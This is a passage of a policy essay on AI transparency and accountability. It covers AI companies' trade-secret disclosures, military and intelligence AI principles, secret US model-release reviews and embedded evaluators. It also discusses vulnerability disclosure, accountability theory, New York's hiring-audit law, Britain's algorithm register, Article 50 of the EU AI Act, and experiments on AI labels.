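How much a company discloses seems to depend a lot on who its customers are. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, four of the 13 companies, sell mainly to other businesses. On average, these four earned about five times as many points as the other nine on the indicators about data, labour and computing, which are closest to the trade secrets xAI wants to protect. The three highest scorers overall were also among these four.

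A plausible explanation is that business customers ask where a model's data came from. A bank's lawyers want to know because the bank could end up in court over the data, and it can buy from another company if the answer is poor. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday rarely asks. Disclosure can help IBM win a contract, but it may bring only risk to a consumer company.

Four companies is a small sample, though, and Amazon scored no better than the middle of the table. IBM may also have less to lose, since its models are not among the most capable, so rivals have less reason to copy them. That would still be a commercial incentive, but a different one, in which the firms with the most valuable secrets keep them. This is roughly what xAI says.

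Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' weights, yet they averaged only 30 points, so fear of copying does not fully explain their secrecy. They may want to protect the methods behind their next models. They may also want to avoid lawsuits, since copyright owners could use a detailed list of sources to decide whom to sue. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Trade secret law exists to stop rivals from taking a company's work, not to keep evidence from people with a claim against it. Outsiders cannot tell which motive a company has, which is a good reason for a court or regulator to examine the supposed secret.

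Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. They do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics that developers are most secretive about. They are probably right about consumers, because a rejected loan applicant has no leverage like that of a bank, which can make documentation a condition of buying a model.

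## When security limits who may know

A trade secret protects its owner's business. Governments and AI companies also withhold information because publishing it could endanger people, for example by helping an enemy fool a weapon. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company must show its secret to an official, who decides how much the customer may see. When the secret concerns security, the government often both holds the information and decides who sees it.

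### Traceable to whom?

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that its AI should be "traceable". *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* defines this as "relevant personnel" having an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. The methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent and open to audit. The definition specifies who should understand the system, which many civilian guidelines leave vague, but it does not commit the department to disclosing anything to outsiders.

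Early in its war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Traceable records would help investigators find the outdated entry and whoever relied on it, whether or not an AI tool suggested the target, but the traceability principle does not entitle the girls' families to see those records.

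Fortune (2020) quoted Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, as worrying that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". She pointed out that "appropriate" is open to many interpretations.

The Department of Defense's rules on autonomous weapons are easier to test. *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, "transparent feedback on system status", and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Transparency here means that an operator can tell what the weapon is doing and what it will do next.

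NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021. Under one of them, "explainability and traceability", AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review procedures. The principle doesn't specify who should understand them, but it provides for verification by NATO or its member states, so officials would presumably do the checking.

In the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, U.S. intelligence agencies promise "appropriate transparency to the public and our customers", but only within the limits of security, technology, law and policy. Their customers are the policymakers and commanders who receive intelligence.

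The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) recommends explainable methods "to the extent practicable", so that users, overseers and, "as appropriate", the public understand how and why a system produced its outputs. It lists questions for staff to consider, such as how they would answer a customer who asked "How do you know this?" and whether an auditor could tell which version of a model was in use at a given moment. If a system flagged a traveller as dangerous, analysts might be able to explain why to their supervisor, while the traveller might learn only that they could not board the plane.

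### Which principles still stand

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has not withdrawn its 2020 principles, but its leaders no longer emphasise them. Its strategy of 9 January 2026 redefined "Responsible AI" to involve using models without ideological "tuning" and without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications (Department of War, 2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy but did not mention the 2020 principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called them "conspicuously absent".

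In October, however, the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the principles as the basis of the department's approach. The office, known as the GAO, investigates federal agencies for Congress. A pending U.S. Senate bill refers to the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", presumably so that the department cannot change the bill's meaning by rewriting them.

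The department's AI projects do not always follow its guidance. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets, which grew out of the 2020 principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February. However, the division in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

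In June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. EPIC objects to the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, noting that the earlier memorandum came with a framework of concrete steps to protect people's rights, including bans on certain uses. The new memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. It defines controllability, steerability, reliability and robustness, but not transparency or explainability.

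In this memorandum, controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A commander could control an opaque model in this sense by watching its results and switching it off when they go wrong. China's 2019 principles also put control first but list transparency as one way to achieve it. The White House does require one kind of openness from suppliers. No company may be able to materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

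Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by early September, a classified annex, and matching revisions to the agencies' other policies. ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* are still on the agencies' public website. A copy is also on an archived site, but that doesn't mean anyone has withdrawn them. NATO restated all six of its principles in a later revision of its strategy.

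### The case for telling fewer people

Suppose an army's drones recognise missile launchers mainly by the outline of the roof. If the manufacturer publishes this, the enemy can cover its launchers with tarpaulins the next day, while retraining and retesting the drones may take months. Publishing even an error rate could be dangerous. If the figures show that the drones often miss launchers in fog, the enemy will move its launchers in fog.

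This argument is stronger than the worry about gaming credit scores, because hiding a launcher under a tarpaulin doesn't make it less of a risk, whereas an applicant who starts paying on time does become less of one.

The public doesn't have to see the details if it can rely on someone else to check them. Judges, legislators on intelligence committees and inspectors with security clearances can read material that can't be published. From the GAO's review, for example, citizens learned that some projects were not aligned with the department's own guidance, a finding that would not help anyone fool a targeting system.

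Oversight by vetted people can still fail. From 2006, a secret US court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 an ordinary appeals court, which heard from both sides, held that the law did not authorise it. Supporters of restricted disclosure can fairly say that the remedy was a better court, with someone to argue against the government, rather than publication of every intelligence method, but the appeals court heard the case only after Snowden's leak.

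### Safety or competition?

OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave two reasons, the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models. OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would become more important.

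One possible way to separate security motives from commercial ones is to ask who could use each detail. Knowing the number of weights in GPT-4 would help a rival laboratory decide how large a model to build, but it would not help a scammer, who could not afford to train such a model. By that test, the motive for hiding the number looks commercial.

But OpenAI could reply that helping rivals is itself a safety risk. Its system card for GPT-4 warned that racing between developers could lower safety standards. On that view, publishing a detail that helps a competitor catch up would intensify the race, so withholding it would serve both safety and OpenAI's commercial interests. This argument may be sincere, but it would justify withholding almost anything of commercial value, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether safety requires a particular secret.

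How long a company keeps information secret can help show whether security is the reason. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released smaller versions first, found no strong evidence of misuse, and published the full model that November. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, it had still not published the model's size, although by then anyone could download models of similar ability. The danger of revealing the size had surely shrunk. OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to keep it secret, or simply no reason to go back and publish it.

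### Security exceptions in law

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact material to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore at least see whether the stated reason was commercial, and an investigator can later check that reason against the full version.

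Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover police and migration authorities. Most high-risk systems on the Act's list go into a public EU database, but those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

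Entries in the secure section also leave out the description of the data a system uses and how it operates. Other public bodies have to include a summary of how their use of a system could affect fundamental rights, but police forces and border agencies do not. The officials who supervise these forces and agencies can demand the underlying documents but do not receive them automatically.

An asylum seeker should still learn that a high-risk system helped to decide their case, because the Act separately requires the deployer to tell them. The secure section mainly hinders reporters and researchers, who cannot use it to find out how many such systems a country has or what they are for. There is good reason to hide how a smuggling-detection system works, but much less to hide the existence of software that translates asylum interviews.

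The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires "adequate transparency and oversight", but it excludes national defence completely. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. Each country makes the first judgement about which activities qualify. These exceptions are broader than California's because they depend on an activity's purpose rather than on whether publishing a particular fact would be dangerous.

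### Release rules that the public cannot read

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a system for the US government to examine powerful models before release. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They would then design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The government would get access up to 30 days before release.

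The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but the government soon began to influence releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under government pressure, at first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

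The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Allen's (2026) *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* describes a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy to enforce its request for information. Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions* notes that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

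The government has good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. A published test could show attackers which skills the agencies fear most, and developers could train their models to look harmless on it. But the government could still say which models need review, how long review takes, who decides and how a company can appeal, without revealing any method of attack. If a capability threshold is sensitive, officials could redact that number and publish the rest.

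US agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order follows the administration's preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking. Secrecy makes that discretion harder to challenge, because a small developer could not tell whether the officials who delayed its release had treated a larger competitor the same way.

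### Assessors inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders see more of what they keep from the public. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

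Anthropic compared METR's staff to the bank examiners who work full-time inside large banks. American examiners have the legal power to demand documents, but their findings on individual banks are mostly confidential. METR can publish its findings, but it has no such power and depends on a company's continued consent. Assessors who could both demand documents by law and publish their findings would serve the public better.

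An embedded assessor can notice problems that a company would leave out of a system card, and can judge whether a proposed redaction protects a real secret. A reader who sees only the published version can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained an embarrassing test result or instructions for an attack. Assessors could help by always saying whether the redactions changed their overall conclusion, which would take one sentence and reveal nothing dangerous.

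### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Computer security experts have argued for decades about whether to make software flaws public. In the 1990s, software companies often did nothing when researchers privately told them about a flaw, so some researchers began to publish the details to make customers demand a repair. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment.

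Publishing flaws also helped attackers find them, so many researchers now compromise by giving the company a deadline before they publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, gives companies 90 days to fix one. If the company meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update.

Keeping a security flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when criminals used the flaw in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Announcing the flaw earlier would also have carried a risk, because criminals would have learned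 of it before every hospital had updated its computers.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the lessons from software carry over to AI research. Publication does more harm if attackers can use the knowledge and would not have found it themselves. It does more good if it leads defenders to a remedy that works and spreads quickly. Software flaws often have such a remedy, because a company can write one repair and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same for AI, since some misuse exploits human habits or social institutions, which nobody can patch.

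Their questions give different answers for different kinds of information:

| What becomes public | Would attackers learn it anyway? | Can defenders fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a web browser | Often, in time | Yes, usually within weeks |
| A weakness in a common encryption method | Perhaps not for years | Yes, but replacing it everywhere is slow |
| A cheap way to imitate a relative's voice | Probably | Only partly, by teaching people to be suspicious |
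| How often a border system wrongly flags innocent travellers | It is of little use to them | Yes, by changing the system or how officers use it |

The second row became a practical problem in early December 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

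Delaying disclosure of a way to break encryption is easy to justify. Banks, browsers and phones use the same encryption methods, and replacing one everywhere can take years. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they know how.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), but opposed slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers may learn of the weaknesses anyway. Such secrets used to last longer. In the 1970s, IBM's researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, strengthened a new American encryption standard against it, and kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Academic researchers did not publish it until about 1990.

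Goldwasser's argument is convincing about research, since stopping it in two American companies would not stop it in other countries, but it doesn't show when the findings should be published. The people who maintain encryption standards and software need them early so they can start on replacements, while everyone else can wait. The NSA should not be the only one to decide how long, because it also spies on encrypted messages and may benefit when a weakness stays unrepaired. A fixed publication deadline, like Project Zero's but longer, would limit that conflict of interest.

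### What the affected person can be told

This leaves open what a government owes someone who loses a visa or a job because of secret evidence. Since the late 1990s, British courts have used special advocates in some security cases. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue for the person concerned, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must learn enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate effectively.

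Governments could apply the same rule to decisions made with AI. A special advocate could examine the model and its records, while the person affected learned the substance of the allegation. The students who lost their visas under "Catch and Revoke" could have responded if officials had told them which post counted against them. They had written the posts, so naming one would have revealed little about how the tool worked.

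## What accountability means and whether public disclosure produces it

A student who learns which post led to the loss of their visa still needs someone with the power to restore it. Most guidelines cover this under a separate principle, accountability, but few say who has to answer to whom, and some read as if publishing information were enough. New York City, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all written disclosure rules for AI, and the first results suggest that publishing information usually isn't enough.

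### An actor, a forum and consequences

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made England's landowners declare what they possessed, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), points out that authorities now answer to citizens instead. He also compares the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" because he thinks people use it too loosely.

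He himself defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The consequences can be a fine or just bad publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can usually only recommend a remedy and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

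Suppose a banking regulator asks a bank why it refuses so many applicants under 25. The bank is accountable in Bovens's sense if it has to reply and the regulator can reject the answer and fine it. If the bank instead puts its refusal rates on its website, where nobody in particular has to read them, it has been transparent but has not yet answered to anyone. Bovens calls open government and freedom of information prerequisites for accountability, but not accountability itself.

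He also excludes consultation, because it happens before a decision. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the EU expert group received more than 500 comments on its draft. The consultation gave people a say in the text but did not make any company answer for its AI.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is a quality of organisations that behave responsibly, from accountability as a mechanism, which is the relationship with a forum. A company can develop the virtue alone, or at least claim to have it, but the mechanism requires another party.

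### What the guidelines leave out

Section 1.7 of the EU expert group's guidelines covers auditability, reporting of harms, trade-offs and redress. Internal and external auditors should be able to assess a system, and systems that affect fundamental rights should be open to independent audit. Organisations should identify and limit harm, and whistleblowers, trade unions and others who raise legitimate concerns need protection. If two requirements conflict, such as accuracy and explainability, whoever chooses between them must document the choice and answer for it. If no choice is ethically acceptable, the organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form. People who suffer unjust harm should have an accessible way to obtain redress.

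This comes closest to a full accountability relationship, but the group does not say what happens to a company that ignores its auditor or who decides whether a harm was unjust.

UNESCO's strongest provisions concern which actor is accountable. Under paragraph 42, responsibility and liability for decisions based "in any way" on an AI system must always ultimately fall on AI actors, according to their roles. Paragraph 35 specifies that these must be people or existing legal entities, so the bank cannot blame the software, even if a loan officer merely signed what it recommended. Paragraph 43 calls for oversight, impact assessment, audits and whistleblower protection but does not specify who should carry them out. Only a later chapter on policy covers consequences, asking governments to investigate and redress harms through strong enforcement.

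The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* makes AI actors accountable for the "proper functioning" of their systems and for respecting the OECD's other principles. These actors should keep records that allow "responses to inquiry", though the principle does not specify whose inquiries. According to *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, the 2024 revision also moved risk management into this principle. This added to what companies should do internally.

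The OECD distinguishes accountability from liability in its commentary. Liability means adverse legal consequences, while accountability means being able to explain one's decisions and, after a bad outcome, acting to get a better one in future. A scoring company that mixed up two people's files could therefore count as accountable if it explained the mistake and repaired its software, even if the applicant it had wronged got nothing. This definition is much closer to Bovens's concept of accountability as a virtue than to his concept of it as a mechanism.

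NIST treats "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI and writes that accountability "presupposes transparency". In this passage, NIST defines transparency but not accountability. It says that redress often depends on transparency but doesn't say who should provide redress.

| | EU expert group | UNESCO | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Clearest for trade-offs, where the decision-maker answers | AI actors, according to their roles | AI actors, according to their roles | AI actors, with no duties assigned |
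| Forum | Internal and external auditors | Oversight and audit, by unnamed bodies | Whoever makes an inquiry | None |
| Questions | Auditors can assess algorithms, data and design | Audits must be possible | Records must allow a reply | Information should be available |
| Judgement | Auditors' evaluations | Audits and impact assessments | Not covered | Not covered |
| Consequences | Redress for unjust harm | Liability; enforcement left to governments | Doing better next time | Redress mentioned, not required |

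Some elements missing from a guideline's accountability principle appear elsewhere in the same document. UNESCO's passage on transparency, for example, lets people put their case to a member of staff who can correct a decision. Australia's principles, which *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) reproduces, state under "accountability" that the people responsible for each phase of a system should be identifiable, and under "contestability" that there should be a timely way to challenge its use.

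Any of these documents could have said that an outside body must be able to demand answers from the organisation, and that inadequate answers must have consequences. It would be unfair to expect an international text to go further and name a court or set a fine.

### Records for managers and rights for the public

An organisation can keep excellent records without being accountable to anyone. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) examines 16 guidelines for the public sector and finds that they use "transparency" for both internal control and public transparency. Internal control means that an organisation documents, tests and monitors its systems, trains its staff and plans for failures. Public transparency means people outside the organisation have a right to information, for example about which systems a ministry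 uses and why.

Their example is a public employee who ranks job candidates with software. She is poorly trained, has little time, and does not know that the software is unsuitable for this job. She can truthfully explain that the ranking seemed the best method available, but a rejected candidate would learn nothing useful from that. The manager who skipped the training and the company that made the software could give a better answer, but the candidate has no right to question either.

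Good internal records would show who skipped the training, but if only managers can read them, they help the organisation control its staff without making the organisation itself answerable. Loi and Spielkamp argue that an auditor can make it answerable if the auditor has a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, someone can punish a refusal, and the auditor is answerable to the public. They call this indirect public accountability, because citizens act through the legislature that gives the auditor these powers. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI do not fully meet these conditions, because they depend on the companies' consent.

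Financial audits work this way, and Loi and Spielkamp admit that these systems often fail, "sometimes spectacularly". Still, the guidelines fell short of even this model, because they were clear about identifying the people in charge but not about what auditors may demand or what the audits are for.

Loi and Spielkamp also argue for public transparency on grounds that do not depend on results. Suppose a software company's chief executive has better moral judgement than the government and quietly builds it into the software that the government uses. People get better decisions, but they no longer govern themselves. On this view, citizens have a right to see how officials use AI, even if they never exercise that right. The argument is persuasive for a welfare office but much weaker for the bank, which does not govern its applicants. For private companies, Loi and Spielkamp rely mainly on the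 threat of reputational damage.

### Seeing a system without power over it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that exposure does much by itself. They list ten limits of transparency as a way to govern algorithms, several of which have little to do with technology. For example, publicity works by shaming people, and some organisations are not vulnerable to shame. Companies that trade in personal data have survived years of exposure, partly because people can seldom trace the source of a given fact about them.

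Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. An organisation can make this harder by releasing so much that people miss the important parts. Even a complete release describes a system only at one moment, and the organisation may change the system later.

Ananny and Crawford also object to the idea of looking "inside" a system, because its effects depend on the people and rules around it. If the scoring company published its formula, an applicant still could not tell that the bank's loan officers never overrule a low score. Ananny and Crawford would rather look across the whole arrangement, including the software, the staff and the incentives. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, a talk at the European Parliament, the technology scholar danah boyd (2016) similarly said that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and obscures the politics at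 stake.

The usual reply is that disclosure is necessary even if not sufficient. NIST accepts that a transparent system may be unfair or inaccurate, but adds that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is. Sanderson and colleagues treat transparency as a necessary component of accountability. The two sides do not disagree much, because Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code.

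A forum does need information, but the information need not be public. A court can read the bank's files in private and order the bank to compensate an applicant. A law could even make the bank pay for certain mistakes without anyone having to understand the model. Publication matters most where no official is watching, because reporters and researchers may then be the only people asking questions. But a company can also ignore them most easily in those cases.

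### New York's audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, specifically software used for hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three duties that Local Law 144 places on employers who use such software. They must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on a website, and notify candidates in the city.

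The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not itself require employers to stop using a tool with a low one, although discrimination law still applies.

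According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer can leave certain years out of the data as long as it says so.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these disclosures, searching as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3 per cent). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer first decides whether its own tool does. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such software, has decided that its software doesn't count, or is ignoring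 the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been good, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them, so the published audits are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

The law did create a forum, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which can fine employers up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the department had used these powers. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and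 found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years. The low number is unsurprising because applicants are often unaware that AI tools are screening them, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants whose employers had not posted a notice had the most reason to complain, but they may not have known the tools were in use. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department promised to be more active.

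Local Law 144 includes most of Bovens's elements of accountability, but in practice the forum asked few questions, so employers risked little by staying silent. The audits also could not measure how the tools affect people at work. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of those effects.

The city has had similar trouble with its own software. In August 2026 the Comptroller criticised it for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That is progress, but it does not show how many tools agencies left unreported.

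### Britain's register of public algorithms

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies, such as benefits offices, a common form for describing the algorithmic tools they use. It does not apply to private companies such as banks. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and required it for central departments in February 2024, with some other national bodies to follow. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal directly with the public.

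Each record starts with a short, plain-language description of what the tool does and why the department uses it. A longer section covers the data, the model, human oversight, the risks, and how people can appeal. Departments can leave out information that freedom of information law would let them withhold, such as for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality. The duty is government policy, not statute, and there is no fine for ignoring it.

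Departments were slow to comply. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that the register contained nine records, none of them from the Home Office or about the tools used in the welfare system. A parliamentary committee counted 33 records in January 2025 and criticised the slow progress. The register has grown since then, but readers still cannot tell how complete it is.

Eight days after its first story, the Guardian reported on an internal assessment of a machine-learning system that selects benefit claims for fraud checks. The assessment found that the system wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others. The public learned of this through a freedom of information request, not through the register.

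Unlike the register, freedom of information lets people choose the question, requires the department to respond, and allows an independent commissioner to order it to release the answer. But people can only ask about tools they have heard of, and a good register would tell them which tools exist, so the two work better together.

### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is mostly about notice. Its duties cover four situations:

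- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect where it came from. The 2026 amendment gave generators already on the market a few extra months to comply.
- Deployers must inform people exposed to systems that try to recognise their emotions or sort them into categories by their physical features.
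- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

There are exceptions, including some for criminal investigations, and satire and art need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first contact. National authorities can impose far heavier fines than New York can, up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower).

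If a European bank's chatbot tells the applicant that they were refused, Article 50 of the Act requires the bank to say that the chatbot is a machine. It does not require the bank to say that a machine scored the applicant, because the applicant never deals with the scoring system. A separate article requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when such a system helps to make a decision about them, but this duty will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

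### Do labels change what people do?

A notice can change behaviour a great deal. In a field experiment published by Xueming Luo and colleagues in 2019, a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, using staff for some calls and a chatbot for others. The chatbot sold as well as experienced staff when customers were not told what it was, but purchases fell by almost 80 per cent when this was disclosed at the start of the call. The disclosure told customers nothing about the product, so they were reacting to the fact that the caller was a machine.

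In 13 experiments reported in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann also found that people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than those who said nothing. This was true of professors who graded with AI, among others. People were trusted even less when someone else exposed their AI use. They therefore keep the most trust if nobody finds out, so a disclosure rule that nobody enforces rewards those who keep quiet.

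Labelling content as AI-generated can lower readers' trust without improving their judgement. In a 2024 study, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States news headlines, some labelled "AI-generated". The label made people believe a headline less whether it was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it. Many readers assumed that AI had done all the work. A newspaper that labels an accurate headline because AI helped tidy it up could therefore lose credibility for no good reason.

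Labels also sometimes fail where regulators most want them to work. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. Most people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the arguments were. In a study by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky published in 2026, people who had been told that a video confession was a deepfake still let it influence their view of the person's guilt.

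These results are consistent. A label shows where a message came from, which affects how people feel about the sender. But readers who find the argument convincing have no particular reason to change their minds, because the label gives no information about whether the argument is sound. Protecting voters from false claims requires someone to check the claims and label the false ones as false.

UNESCO treats notice as the first step in challenging a decision, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether it serves that purpose. To find out, researchers would have to tell some refused applicants about the score and not others, then count how many in each group asked for a review and how many won.

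### Disclosures that people use

American mortgage lending is an older and more successful example. A 1975 law requires lenders to report where they make their home loans. In 1988 the Atlanta Journal-Constitution used these reports to show that the city's banks lent far more often in white neighbourhoods than in black ones with similar incomes. The banks soon promised millions of dollars in new loans. In 1989 Congress made lenders report the race and income of each applicant and whether they got the loan. The Justice Department investigated one Atlanta lender and settled with it in 1992.

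The reports helped because all the lenders had to answer the same questions, so a reporter could compare them. Someone able to analyse the data wanted to read it, and a government department could act on the reporter's findings. Lenders could not avoid the law just by deciding that it did not cover their loans.

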